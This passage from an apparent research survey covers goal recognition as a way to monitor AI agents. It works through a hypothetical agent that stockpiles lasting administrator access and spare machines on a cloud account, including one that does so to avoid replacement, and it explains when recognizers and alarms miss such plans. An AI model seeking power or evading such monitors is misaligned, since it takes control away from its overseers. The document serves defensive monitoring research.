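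These figures describe models' answers to prompts, not plans that a model carried out. In one prompt, the model is helping organize a climate conference that some skeptics plan to attend, and it is asked whether it would consider subtle ways of managing them. A model can describe such a scheme without any tendency to carry it out, and an agent with real access might act without describing anything.

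The measurements are also rough. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69 percent of answers on average and on only 55 percent at the peak. The researchers also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, or word fragments. If the model learned to reason longer during training, more of its later answers may have been cut off before reaching a proposal, which would lower the rate.

Even so, the results show why reusing old likelihoods is risky. On identical prompts, the rate differed by a factor of four between two versions of one model. A company's estimate of how often its agents seek extra access could be badly wrong after the next update.

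### How much a shared action reveals

Suppose 1 percent of runs involve stockpiling and the rest are permitted work. The table shows the probability that a run involves stockpiling after one, three and five actions, if every action has the same likelihood ratio.

| Likelihood ratio of each action | After 1 action | After 3 actions | After 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1.5% | 3% | 7% |
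| 3 | 3% | 21% | 71% |
| 10 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |

Several actions can together distinguish two plans even if each action is only weak evidence. One action that is three times as likely from a stockpiling agent as from an agent that isn't stockpiling is weak evidence, but five such actions make stockpiling the more likely explanation.

"Stockpile" takes only four actions on the cloud account, though. If each had a ratio of 3, the probability would be 45 percent when the agent finished. Early recognition therefore needs at least one action with a high ratio near the start.

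The table also assumes that the actions are independent once the goal is known. Suppose the agent requests a credential, reads the reply, saves the credential, logs in with it and opens the settings page. Any agent that made the request would probably do the other four things too. Only the request has a ratio of 3, so the probability is 3 percent, not 71. To avoid counting the same evidence repeatedly, the recognizer has to estimate how likely each action is given both the goal and the actions before it.

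Early actions can reveal a goal when the candidate goals have little in common, as in the Monroe benchmark. The details of an action can also help. Requesting a credential fits both "migrate" and "stockpile", but requesting one with no expiry date fits "stockpile" much better. A recognizer that records only the type of action would lose this evidence.

### Looking for the sub-goal

An agent might stockpile machines to do better on a test, to avoid replacement, or for some reason nobody has thought of. Suppose there are ten such final goals, each with a prior of 0.1 percent, and all ten lead to the same actions. The agent then takes five independent actions, each three times as likely under any of these goals as under permitted work. The probability of each goal rises to only 7 percent, but the probability that the agent has one of the ten rises to 71 percent.

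The recognizer therefore assigns a fairly high probability to stockpiling but can barely distinguish between the possible reasons for it. This may be enough to raise an alarm, since the company can withdraw the credential without knowing why the agent requested it. Investigators would still want to learn the reason afterward, to prevent the same thing in other runs.

A company could go further and look for any gain in access, as an alarm based on empowerment would, without naming a goal. But then it would also catch the permitted work that requires access. How much permitted work it catches depends on how narrowly it defines the sub-goal:

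| Sub-goal | Permitted runs that reach it | Probability of stockpiling | Actions left in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any administrator access | 31% | 3% | 3 |
| Administrator access that outlasts the task | 0.5% | 67% | 2 |
| Lasting access and two spare machines | 0.01% | 99% | 0 |

The 31 percent comes from the earlier cost-difference example, where many agents make the request needlessly. The other two shares are invented. The table assumes that every stockpiling agent reaches each sub-goal and starts from the same 1 percent prior.

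A broad sub-goal triggers the alarm early, but the alarm is nearly always false. Narrowing the sub-goal until the alarm is nearly always right delays it until it's too late. Even in the middle row, the agent already has lasting access by the time the alarm goes off. To do better, the company needs permitted work and stockpiling to differ at an earlier step.

### Worst-case distinctiveness

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, introduced a measure of how long two plans can stay identical. They call it *worst-case distinctiveness*, or wcd. It is the length of the longest prefix that an optimal plan for one goal can share with an optimal plan for another:

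wcd = max |π|, where π begins an optimal plan for G′ and an optimal plan for G″, with G′ ≠ G″

One example is an airport hall with domestic gates at one far corner and international gates at the other. A passenger going to either can walk four steps straight ahead before turning left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness (wcd) is 4. A lower wcd is better for the recognizer because once an optimal agent has taken more actions than the wcd, and the recognizer has seen all of them, only one goal on the list is consistent with the agent's behavior.

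One way to calculate the wcd is to imagine two agents, one for each goal, that start together. Each action they take together counts slightly less than it would if they took it separately, and a planner finds the plans that get both agents to their goals with the lowest total. This reduction keeps them together for as long as possible, but it has to be small enough that a detour never lowers the total. The point where they separate gives the wcd for that pair of goals, and the largest value over all pairs is the wcd for the whole list.

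On the cloud account, the shortest plan for "report" starts with loading the data, so it shares no first step with the others. The shortest plans for "migrate" and "stockpile" both start with the credential request and then differ, so the wcd is 1. If an agent follows a shortest plan, its second action always reveals its goal, but that action may be creating the second administrator account.

The wcd is higher for agents that waste actions. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) allow airport passengers up to two extra steps, which raises the wcd from 4 to 6. If the company allows its agent one wasted action, the wcd on the cloud account rises from 1 to 3. An agent could request the credential, then create the larger machine and a second administrator account. The wasted action could be the second account, if the agent is migrating, or the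 larger machine, if it is stockpiling.

The wcd ignores how common each plan is. Few migrating agents would create an administrator account by mistake, so a recognizer that uses probabilities could raise the alarm sooner. The wcd also treats every pair of goals as equally important, though confusing "report" with "migrate" for a few steps would matter little to the company. It is therefore more useful for comparing possible designs of the account than for deciding when to sound an alarm.

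### Redesigning the environment

Keren and colleagues use the measure to improve the environment before any agent enters it. In the airport, one well-placed barrier forces passengers to turn left or right immediately, which lowers the wcd from 4 to 0. They require that no passenger's shortest route becomes longer. If passengers may take two extra steps, it takes three barriers to bring the wcd to 0.

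The company could similarly split the credential by introducing a narrow permission that lets an agent start one larger machine and expires with the task. It would also have to keep the report's data off machines started in any other way, or migrating agents could continue to use administrator credentials. "Migrate" would then begin with a request for the narrow permission and would still take five actions. "Stockpile" would begin with the request for an administrator credential, so the wcd would be 0.

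For agents that may waste one action, the wcd would fall from 3 to 2. More importantly, an observer could identify "stockpile" as soon as the agent created a second administrator account, since neither of the other plans could include that step with only one wasted action.

How much the redesign helps at the moment of the request depends on how careful the agent is. With the same priors and the cost-difference formula from earlier, the probability of stockpiling after an administrator request is:

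| How strongly the agent prefers cheap plans | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly (β = 1) | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Strongly (β = 5) | 9% | 60% |

The redesign makes a big difference for the careful agent because it removes a harmless agent's only good reason to request administrator access. It makes almost no difference for the careless agent, because most of its requests come from report-writing runs that never needed the credential. The company would also have to reduce those mistaken requests, for example by naming the narrow permission in the out-of-memory error message.

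In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried redesign with people, who also take needless steps. They first recorded 200 people finding their way through small grids. In a held-out test, a model that assumed people take a shortest path predicted 71 percent of their moves, while a neural network trained on their behavior predicted 84 percent. The researchers then used the network to redesign 30 grids so that the paths of people with different destinations would diverge sooner.

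Another 200 people used either the original grids or one of three redesigned sets. In the set based on the neural network, people heading for different destinations generally shared fewer first moves than in the other sets, and a Bayesian recognizer identified their destinations more accurately from partial paths. This is good evidence that redesign can work for imperfect agents. However, there were only two destinations, and the researchers allowed up to 20 changes to a 36-cell grid. A company could hardly rebuild its cloud account that thoroughly, and its employees would object to the changes.

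### Gathering evidence actively

A company can also choose what to watch and when to ask questions. *Active goal recognition* treats these choices as a planning problem for the observer. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) gave an early formulation that accounts for what the observer gives up by watching. In its example, a household robot has to clean a bathroom and fetch food, but also work out which door a person will use so that it can open the door in time. Watching the person leaves the robot less time for its other jobs.

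*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an observer whose only job is to identify an agent's goal, and who can place one monitor on a map with two possible destinations. A monitor on the route to both destinations will almost certainly detect the agent but reveal little about where it's going. A monitor on the route to only one of them is more useful, because even detecting nothing is evidence that the agent is heading for the other. On the original cloud account, a monitor for credential requests is like the one on the shared route. A monitor for new administrator accounts would distinguish "migrate" from "stockpile" much better, but later.

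Zhang and colleagues tested several observers on grids with three possible destinations. Each observer could see only a small area in front of it and had to move around to find the agent. The agent's routes looked imperfect because it was avoiding penalties the observers didn't know about. The table shows how often each observer gave the true destination a probability above 50 percent by the end of the run.

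| Observer | Small grid, starting near | Small grid, starting far | Large grid, starting near | Large grid, starting far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for the agent, then follows it | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Heads for the agent's most likely position | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Plans several moves ahead | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The last two observers chose better places to look than the others did, and they also learned from failing to see the agent. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues gave both inference methods the same observations. The method that used failed sightings did better in every setting, so part of the improvement came from better inference, which would also help an observer that couldn't move.

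Planning ahead didn't always help. In the large grids, the planning observer looked only about four steps ahead on average, which was often too few to find a distant agent.

The timing is less encouraging for an alarm. The best result came from the large grid with a nearby start, where the observer settled on the true destination with an average of 51 percent of the run remaining. Runs where it never settled count as 0 percent. In the large grid with a distant start, the best figure was 22 percent. On the cloud account, the agent is halfway through "stockpile" after two actions, and by then it may already have lasting access.

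The observer's objective could also be a problem. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the observer tries to maximize the sum of the squared probabilities of the goals, which is highest when the observer is sure of one goal. Suppose the priors are again 0.90 for "report", 0.09 for "migrate" and 0.01 for "stockpile". Learning whether the agent is migrating would raise the expected score by 0.162, while learning whether it is stockpiling would raise it by only 0.018. The observer would therefore favor checking for migration, which is harmless, by a factor of about nine. A company would have to change the objective to reflect the harm that each mistake could do.

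The company could also respond to the request in a way that helps tell the two kinds of agent apart. Suppose that, on the original account, it answers each request for an administrator credential by offering a temporary permission for one larger machine. That is enough for a migrating agent to do its work, but a stockpiling agent has to ask again or try something else. Suppose also that 5 percent of harmless agents and 60 percent of stockpiling agents repeat the original request. If the probability of stockpiling was 3 percent after the first request, it rises to 27 percent if the agent repeats the request and falls to 1.3 percent if it doesn't.

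This evidence would arrive before the agent gained any administrator access, and most harmless agents would lose little time. However, the calculation assumes that a stockpiling agent doesn't realize the offer is a test. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume a keyhole setting.

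## Goals and plans missing from the recognizer's list

Someone at the company put "stockpile" on the goal list before the agent made its request. If nobody had thought of stockpiling, none of the methods described so far could have identified it. Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming*, acknowledge that the standard definition of the task assumes the true goal is on the list. This *closed-world assumption* has persisted through several changes of method. Gusmão and colleagues use a language model as the recognizer but still give it a finite list that contains the true goal.

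### What happens when the true goal is missing

Suppose the company lists only "report" and "migrate", but the agent is stockpiling. The costs and priors are the same as in the earlier cost-difference example, with β = 1. The table shows the recognizer's output as the agent works through its plan. The last column is the sum of prior times likelihood over the listed goals, before α scales the probabilities to add up to 1.

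| Latest action | Report | Migrate | Sum before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the credential | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0.308 |
| Creates a second administrator account | 81.6% | 18.4% | 0.131 |
| Starts a spare machine | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0.053 |
| Starts another spare machine | 79.1% | 20.9% | 0.020 |

In the first row, deleting "stockpile" only redistributes its 3 percent among the rest, and nothing in the result shows that something is missing. Even the sum before scaling barely changes, from 0.317 to 0.308.

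The recognizer does worse in the later rows, where it still gives a 79 percent probability that the agent is writing a report even though the agent has finished stockpiling. Each new action is as useless for a report as for a migration, so the odds between the two hardly change. The sum before scaling falls by a factor of 15, whereas in a report run with no wasted actions it would stay at 0.45 or more. But scaling removes this information, and most recognizers report only the scaled probabilities.

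Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, ran this kind of deletion as an experiment. A simulated agent crossed a ten-meter square toward one of two points, with a round obstacle in the way. The researchers took its actual destination off the list, leaving the other point and two more that lay well away from its path. These are the results at the end of 200 runs:

| Recognizer | Runs with at least 90% on a wrong goal | Average probability of the top goal |
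|---|---|---|
| OWR, which follows a hand-written model of motion | 100% | 1.00 |
| Simple rule using distance and heading | 95% | 0.98 |
| Particle filter, which tracks many weighted guesses | 38% | 0.82 |
| WoRD, which learns typical paths from recordings | 3% | 0.80 |

On average, WoRD and the particle filter were about equally confident in a wrong goal. WoRD's large advantage in the first column depends on the 90 percent cutoff.

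A low top probability isn't a reliable sign of a missing goal either. When Anschel and Keren left the true goal on the list and added six irrelevant ones, WoRD's average top probability was 0.60, lower than when the true goal was missing. (The comparison is rough, since the 0.80 comes only from the last moment of each run.)

### Missing routes, wrong models and wrong priors

A recognizer can also fail when the true goal is on its list. The table compares a missing goal with three other gaps in what the company knows.

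| What is wrong | Example on the cloud account | Does a planner repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| A goal is missing | Nobody listed "stockpile" | No |
| A route to a listed goal is missing | Nobody thought of editing a nightly script that runs with administrator rights | Yes, if the designer has described the script and the editing |
| The model of an action is wrong | The backup tool can create accounts, but the company thinks it only copies files | No |
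| The priors are wrong | One agent in 100 stockpiles, but the company assumes one in 10,000 | No |

A planner works out routes from the action descriptions, so a wrong description can make its results wrong. If the designer's description of the backup tool leaves out account creation, the planner will treat using the tool as a wasted step in "stockpile", even though it may be the main step. With the wrong prior in the table, the recognizer would understate the odds of stockpiling by a factor of 100, however good its planner was.

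*A New Heuristic-Based Model of Goal Recognition Without Libraries* (Pattison, 2015) tries to do without the goal list as well. Its recognizer draws candidate goals from the facts that an agent could make true. On the cloud account, "the agent has permanent administrator access" would become a candidate without anyone listing it, as long as the model included that fact. Thousands of harmless facts would also become candidates, and someone would still have to decide which candidates should trigger an alarm.

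### Three assumptions that suit an AI agent badly

Masters and Vered compiled their 20 assumptions by going through papers on model-based recognition and noting which simplifications each one dropped. New methods usually start with nearly all of the simplifications, and later papers drop them one or two at a time. By 2021, papers had not yet dropped the assumption of a closed list of goals. Masters and Vered mention a goal outside the known set only at the end, as an idea for future work. Three of the default assumptions matter especially for a language-model agent.

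Goal recognizers assume by default that the agent has one goal, which never changes. Masters and Vered found explicit handling of changing goals only in work by Baker and colleagues, and they write that this line of research doesn't seem to have caught on. If a language model picks up a new goal from instructions in a file it opens, that goal may well be missing from a list drawn up for the assigned task, even if the list was complete when the run started.

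Another default is equal priors. Masters and Vered complain that it's often unclear whether a paper's priors stay equal throughout or only start out equal and then change with each observation. The two approaches can produce different answers. Results from equal priors also depend on how finely the designer divides the list of goals. With the three original goals, equal priors gave "stockpile" a probability of 49 percent after the credential request. If the designer splits "report" into ten kinds of report and again treats all goals as equally likely, the figure drops to 22 percent, even though the agent and the evidence are the same.

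The observer also assumes that the agent shares its model of the world, so it can in effect ask what goal would lead it to take the same actions. Suppose the agent misreads an error message and concludes that it can't load the data without an administrator credential. The agent then believes that every plan for "report" includes the request, so the likelihood of the request under "report" is 1 and the probability of "stockpile" stays at about 1 percent. A company that assumes a careful agent (β = 5) but uses its own model of the account would calculate 9 percent, even though the agent acted carefully given what it believed.

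The alternative is to model the agent's beliefs separately from the facts. But then the recognizer has to infer those beliefs as well as the agent's goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone doesn't determine even the goals.

### Recognition with an incomplete model of the actions

Researchers have measured how well goal recognition works when the recognizer's model of the actions is incomplete. In *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models*, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018) let the recognizer mark some preconditions and effects of actions as possible rather than certain. The agent plans with the complete model, and its goal is on the recognizer's list.

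If K entries are uncertain, there are 2^K complete models that might be the true one. In the intrusion-detection problems, this comes to 16 models when a fifth of the entries are uncertain and 65,536 when four fifths are. Pereira and Meneguzzi avoid checking them all by adapting the landmark method:

1. Take the most optimistic view of every action. Possible preconditions don't have to hold, possible additions always happen, and no action makes a true fact false.
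2. Extract the landmarks for each goal under these conditions.
3. As observations arrive, apply the earlier removal test to the observed actions to find landmarks that the extraction overlooked.

In *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, Pereira (2020) compared the adapted method with the original, which ignores all uncertain entries. The averages below are for the goal-completion score and cover 15 planning domains, with records containing 10 to 100 percent of the agent's actions.

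| Uncertain entries | F1, original | F1, adapted | Goals returned, original | Goals returned, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.75 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.74 | 2.27 | 1.46 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.68 | 3.32 | 1.75 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0.65 | 4.85 | 1.98 |

The adapted method still performs surprisingly well, mostly because of step 3. A version that used only the overlooked landmarks scored between 0.63 and 0.71. An unfamiliar action can therefore provide information about the recognizer's own model, but only after the agent has taken it.

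Some cases are worse than the averages suggest, including intrusion detection, where the agent is a hacker who may want to break into servers, vandalize them or steal data, and the list has about 17 goals. After 30 percent of the actions, or four to five of them, the adapted goal-completion method included the true goal in its answer 86 percent of the time with a fifth of the entries uncertain, but only 24 percent with four fifths uncertain. Under the worst conditions, the adapted uniqueness score did little better than chance. It included the true goal 67 percent of the time after only about two actions, but it returned 10.7 goals on average, and picking that many at random would include the true one 64 percent of the time.

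These experiments are also easier than real use because the model includes every true precondition and effect, at least as a possibility, so the correct model is always among the 2^K candidates. This is the closed-world assumption again, applied to actions instead of goals. A company that never suspected its backup tool had a particular effect would not have listed that effect, even as uncertain.

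### Benchmarks built with one kind of planner

The usual benchmarks may not show when a recognizer knows only some of the ways to reach a goal, because their plans all come from one type of planner. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* opens with an example of five different plans that build the same stack of blocks. The landmark recognizer identified the goal from only one of the five plans when half the actions were removed at random.

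The main experiment used up to five plans for each goal and counted a goal as recognized only if the recognizer succeeded on a minimum share of those plans. The table gives the percentage of the recognizer's answers that were correct under three versions of this rule.

| Actions visible | At least 1 of 5 plans | At least 3 of 5 | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
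| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

This is good evidence that a recognizer's success on one plan is a poor predictor of its success on other plans for the same goal, at least early on. Even if the recognizer caught a stockpiling run that the company staged, it could easily miss an agent that stockpiled differently.

The paper also concludes, on weaker evidence, that the older benchmarks favor recognizers that suit the planners used to create them. With a tenth of the actions visible, the recognizer's accuracy was 85 percent on the older data. On the new data it was 76 percent if the recognizer had to succeed on all five plans for a goal, but 89 percent if one was enough, so whether it got worse depends on which rule is used. Accuracy here also counts goals that the recognizer correctly rejected, which makes it much higher than the figures in the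 table. The five records of a goal also had different actions missing, so some of the variation must come from those gaps rather than the plans. The new plans all came from a single planner too, although it was built to find many plans.

### Adding "none of these"

A recognizer can allow for missing goals by adding one entry to its list that covers all other goals. To apply Bayes' rule, its designers then have to invent a prior for that entry and a likelihood of the observed actions under it.

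Suppose the agent is again stockpiling, and "stockpile" is not on the list. The company gives "none of these" a prior of 1 percent and, for simplicity, leaves the other two priors unchanged. It assumes that an agent with an unlisted goal has a 50 percent chance of taking each observed action.

| Stockpiling actions so far | "None of these", β = 1 | "None of these", β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 4% |
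| 2 | 1.9% | 28% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 79% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 97% |

The new "unknown goal" entry works fairly well for an agent that seldom wastes actions, although the agent already has lasting access by the time the entry's probability passes one half. It hardly works for a careless agent, because "a very clumsy attempt at a report" still explains the actions better than an unknown goal does.

The result also depends heavily on the invented likelihood. If each action has a one in ten chance instead of one in two, the 97 percent in the last row falls to 6 percent. A very high likelihood is also a problem, because "none of these" would then beat the correct goal in ordinary runs.

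Most unlisted goals are harmless. An employee might ask the agent for a slide deck, which nobody thought to put on the list. If such requests outnumber stockpiling ten to one and are equally likely to trigger a "none of these" alarm, only one in eleven of these alarms will involve stockpiling. The company can add slide decks to the list after the first false alarm, but employees will keep thinking of new tasks.

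### Setting a limit on how badly the best goal fits

The company could avoid inventing a likelihood by checking how well the best listed goal explains the actions. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) does this for a robot arm that learns what a person wants from demonstrations and from pushes on the arm. According to the paper, existing methods estimate which hypothesis might be right, "not whether any of the hypotheses are correct". The robot estimates how well it can explain the person's input, and uses this estimate, called *situational confidence*, to decide how to learn from it. While a robot can reasonably learn less from a push it can't explain, a monitor should pay more attention to an action it can't explain.

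In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) build a similar check into the probabilities. They show that standard formulas give counterintuitive results when an agent is even slightly inefficient. Their formula estimates how inefficient the agent is without knowing its goal, and gives less confident probabilities the more inefficient the agent is.

Lower confidence may still leave one item on the list with a high probability, though. If the company lowered β to 0 on the list without "stockpile", the probabilities would return to the priors, which give "report" 91 percent. With unequal priors, the company needs a separate number that shows how poorly the list fits the agent's actions.

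That number could be the count of wasted actions under the best-fitting goal. For the stockpiling agent, it is 0 after the credential request, because the request fits "migrate" perfectly, so no alarm setting catches the agent at that point. The count rises to 1 after the second account, 2 after the first spare machine and 3 after the other. An alarm set to go off at 1 will also go off in every report run with a needless credential request, which at β = 1 is about a quarter of all runs. An alarm set at 2 avoids most of those false alarms, but by then the agent has had lasting access for a whole step.

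Some older recognizers have a limit of this kind by accident. One from 2018, for example, found no explanation for a simulated cook's stray action involving spaghetti. Zhang and colleagues designed a framework to tolerate such actions, which is sensible if the action is a slip. If the action serves an unlisted goal, the strict recognizer's failure is more useful, because the company at least learns that something is wrong.

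### Longer lists and broader sub-goals

The company could also try to list more goals, but this can make the recognizer less accurate even when the true goal is on the list. In Anschel and Keren's test, WoRD's accuracy fell from 93 percent with two goals to 82 percent with two irrelevant goals added and 75 percent with six added.

A recognizer can keep the working list short by proposing goals as it goes. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, tested such a model on a game in which people guess the word someone is spelling with lettered blocks. The model proposes words from combinations of sub-goals that tend to occur together, then uses inverse planning to keep the ones that fit. It was about as accurate as a full calculation over hundreds of words, with a fraction of the computation. Like people, it was sometimes misled by an early combination of letters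 that suggested the wrong word. On the cloud account, the proposals would have to come from combinations in past runs, so the recognizer would have little reason to propose stockpiling if no agent had ever done it.

Broad sub-goals avoid much of the problem because nobody has to guess the agent's final goal. In the earlier example, ten final goals all lead to the same five stockpiling actions. The probability of stockpiling reaches 20 percent if the company has thought of only one of the ten, and about 50 percent if it has thought of four. If the company lists the shared sub-goal, "administrator access that outlasts the task", with a prior that covers all ten, the probability reaches 71 percent, which includes stockpiling for reasons nobody has imagined.

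The drawback of broad sub-goals, as in the previous section, is that permitted work reaches them too. The company also has to know what forms power can take, because an agent that gains influence by becoming the only one that understands the billing system may never reach any sub-goal on the list.

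## The computational cost of recognition

Each goal that a company adds to its list as a precaution also gives the recognizer more to compute. If the agent acts every few seconds, even an accurate answer is useless as an alarm if it takes an hour. Researchers have worked out how hard several versions of the recognition problem can get, and some of the results look discouraging.

An algorithm takes *polynomial time* if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, if the work grows with the cube of the length of the agent's action log, a log twice as long takes eight times as much work. If the work grows exponentially, a single extra action could double it. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed answers a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and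 most computer scientists believe there isn't one. *PSPACE-complete* problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. They are NP-hard and probably harder still, since even checking a proposed answer may take too long.

### Covering and parsing

Kautz and Allen's task is to find the smallest set of library plans that covers the observed actions. This problem is NP-hard. Checking whether a given set covers the actions is easy, but finding the smallest set can require trying a huge number of combinations. Kautz's program considers every way of grouping the observed actions into plans. Three actions can be grouped in 5 ways, ten in 115,975 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion ways.

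Details in the log can rule out most groupings. In one of Kautz's examples, a computer user copies the file "foo" to "bar", copies "jack" to "sprat" and then deletes "foo". Copying a file and deleting the original is a roundabout way to rename it. A user may also copy a file as a backup before editing it, then delete the backup afterward. No plan in the library contains two copy commands, so only three of the five groupings remain. The deletion can't belong with the second copy, because the file names don't match. The explanation with the fewest plans is therefore that the user is renaming "foo" and has started something else with "jack".

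Recognizing a single plan is much easier if its steps come in a fixed order. Vilain's comparison with grammar then applies directly, so standard parsers can recognize the plan in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of actions. If the steps can come in any order, the problem is NP-hard in general. A parser can still handle eight unordered steps, because it can track which steps the agent has finished instead of listing all 40,320 orders. That leaves only 2⁸ = 256 combinations to consider, but the number grows to about a billion with 30 steps.

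Recognition also takes more computation when an agent interleaves plans. If the agent is working through two eight-step plans, each in a fixed order, the recognizer has 9 × 9 = 81 combinations of positions to track. With ten such plans, it has about 3.5 billion. If the grammar rules can repeat without limit, separating even two interleaved plans is NP-hard.

In *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition*, Geib measures the computation required by the number of explanations that any complete algorithm must consider, given the properties of the plan library. An algorithm that considers fewer risks missing one. If the cloud agent makes ten separate credential requests, and each could start its own plan to migrate or to stockpile, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 explanations. If each request might also be needless, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Shared first steps can therefore make recognition slower as well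 as less certain.

### Comparing costs exactly

Meneguzzi and colleagues proved that exact cost-difference recognition is PSPACE-complete. For each goal, the recognizer has to find the lowest cost of any plan that achieves it and the lowest cost of any such plan that includes the observed actions. The first is an ordinary planning problem, and Bäckström and Nebel proved in 1993 that planning is PSPACE-complete. Ramírez and Geffner's marker facts turn the second into another ordinary planning problem, so recognition is no harder than planning.

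In general, an observer can't compare how long two plans would take without computing both times. Whether the credential request was wasteful depends on how long the agent would take without the credential. Doing the task without it could be any planning problem, so a fast way to make the comparison would also be a fast way to solve planning problems.

Planning is hard partly because a problem with a short description can require a very long plan. The Tower of Hanoi takes 15 moves with four disks and more than a billion with thirty. Even checking a plan that long is slow, because a computer has to read all of it.

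The difficulty exists even with a single goal, and it grows with the number of goals because Ramírez and Geffner's method needs two planner calls for each one. Their older pass-or-fail test saves some work by using the plan cost found in the first call as a limit on the second. If the second search exceeds that limit, it can stop because the goal has failed the test.

Using landmarks avoids most of this computation. Finding every landmark is also PSPACE-complete, so Pereira and colleagues extract only some of them, once per recognition problem, with a simplified test that takes polynomial time. After that, the work grows with the number of goals times landmarks per goal times observations. For 1,000 goals with ten landmarks each and a log of 100 actions, that is a million simple checks, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

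### A middle course with linear programming

Meneguzzi and colleagues estimate the costs instead of computing them exactly. They use *linear programming*, a standard method for minimizing a sum subject to constraints. Their program gives each action a a variable Yₐ, which counts how often the agent takes it, and minimizes

Σ cost(a) · Yₐ

subject to constraints that every real plan for the goal must satisfy. For "stockpile", these could be:

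- Y(request credential) + Y(log in with stored password) ≥ 1
- Y(create second account) + Y(remove expiry date) ≥ 1
- Y(start first machine) ≥ 1
- Y(start second machine) ≥ 1

For "stockpile", the minimum is 4 actions, and it stays at 4 when the recognizer adds the constraint Y(request credential) ≥ 1 after the agent requests the credential. For "report", the same constraint raises the minimum from 3 to 4. "Stockpile" therefore ranks higher, but as with landmarks, the result is only a ranking.

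The program is fast because it ignores the order of the actions and allows fractional counts, but it may therefore underestimate how many actions a plan needs. The constraints above leave out the three steps before logging in with the stored password, so the program counts that route as one action instead of four. Meneguzzi and colleagues prove that their estimates never exceed the true value. But the recognizer subtracts one such estimate from another, and the difference can be too high or too low.

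They compared this recognizer with a planner-based one and a landmark-based one on problems averaging 6 to 20 goals. The table shows how closely the set of goals each method returned matched the set an exact calculation would return, where 1 means the two were identical. All the plans in these tests were optimal.

| | Planner | Landmarks | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate records, 10% of actions visible | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
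| Accurate records, all actions visible | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Accurate records, average | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Records with false entries, average | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Time per problem, accurate records | 0.29 s | under 0.01 s | 0.63 s |

The landmark method is fast, but it loses a lot of accuracy when few actions are visible. The linear program is as accurate as the planner in those cases, but it isn't faster. Meneguzzi and colleagues write that it runs twice as fast as the planner, yet their tables show it taking about twice as long. Solving the linear program took only 0.01 to 0.02 seconds and the rest of the time went on preparation, so a better implementation could be much faster. The linear program's total time barely changed as more actions became visible, while the planner's rose from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

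The large advantage on records with false entries may be smaller in practice. The researchers set the linear program to allow for a fifth of the entries being false, which was about right, but a company wouldn't normally know this figure. The program also rounds down the number of entries it may ignore, so it has to explain every observation when there are fewer than five. This can affect "Stockpile", which takes only four actions.

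An earlier version, by Meneguzzi, Miotto and colleagues (2020), in *An LP-Based Approach for Goal Recognition as Planning*, returns more goals when it has seen little of the plan. It multiplies the lowest cost difference by

U = 1 + (estimated plan length − actions seen) / estimated plan length

and keeps every goal below the result. In one example, two goals have differences of 4 and 6, and the estimated plan length is seven. After one action, U is 1.86 and the cutoff is 7.4, so both goals remain. After four actions, the cutoff falls to 5.7 and only the first remains.

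This sensible idea fails on the cloud account because the lowest difference after the credential request is 0, and any multiple of 0 is 0. The recognizer would drop "report", the most common goal, after a single action.

### Hard problems that are easy in practice

A worst-case result shows only that some problems are hard. Ramírez and Geffner note that planners solve many problems quite efficiently despite such results. The cloud account in this example can be described with perhaps a dozen true-or-false facts, which allow 4,096 states, and a computer could search all of them almost instantly. Kautz's method builds a graph of possible explanations that can grow exponentially with the size of the library, but in every example Kautz tried, the graph was smaller than the library because different explanations shared parts.

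When a problem is too large, a recognizer can use a planner that finds a good plan instead of the best one. Small planning errors may then change the result a lot. In the earlier example with a careful agent (β = 5), the credential request raised the probability of "stockpile" to 9 percent. Suppose a fast planner misses the three-action plan for "report" and finds only a four-action plan without the request. The request then no longer looks wasteful for an agent writing a report, and the probability of "stockpile" drops to 1.8 percent. An error in the plan for a harmless goal could therefore prevent an alarm.

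The company could also run the planner only for the sub-goal of gaining standing administrator access, and use past logs to estimate how often permitted work involves the same actions. The planning problem could still be PSPACE-complete in theory, but it would probably be manageable for most accounts.

All these methods need a compact model of the actions, which is a more serious obstacle than exponential running time because a planner can't start without one. One hundred yes-or-no facts can describe about 10³⁰ states, and a planner can work with that many only because a short list of preconditions and effects covers them all. No such list exists for an agent that writes and runs its own programs.

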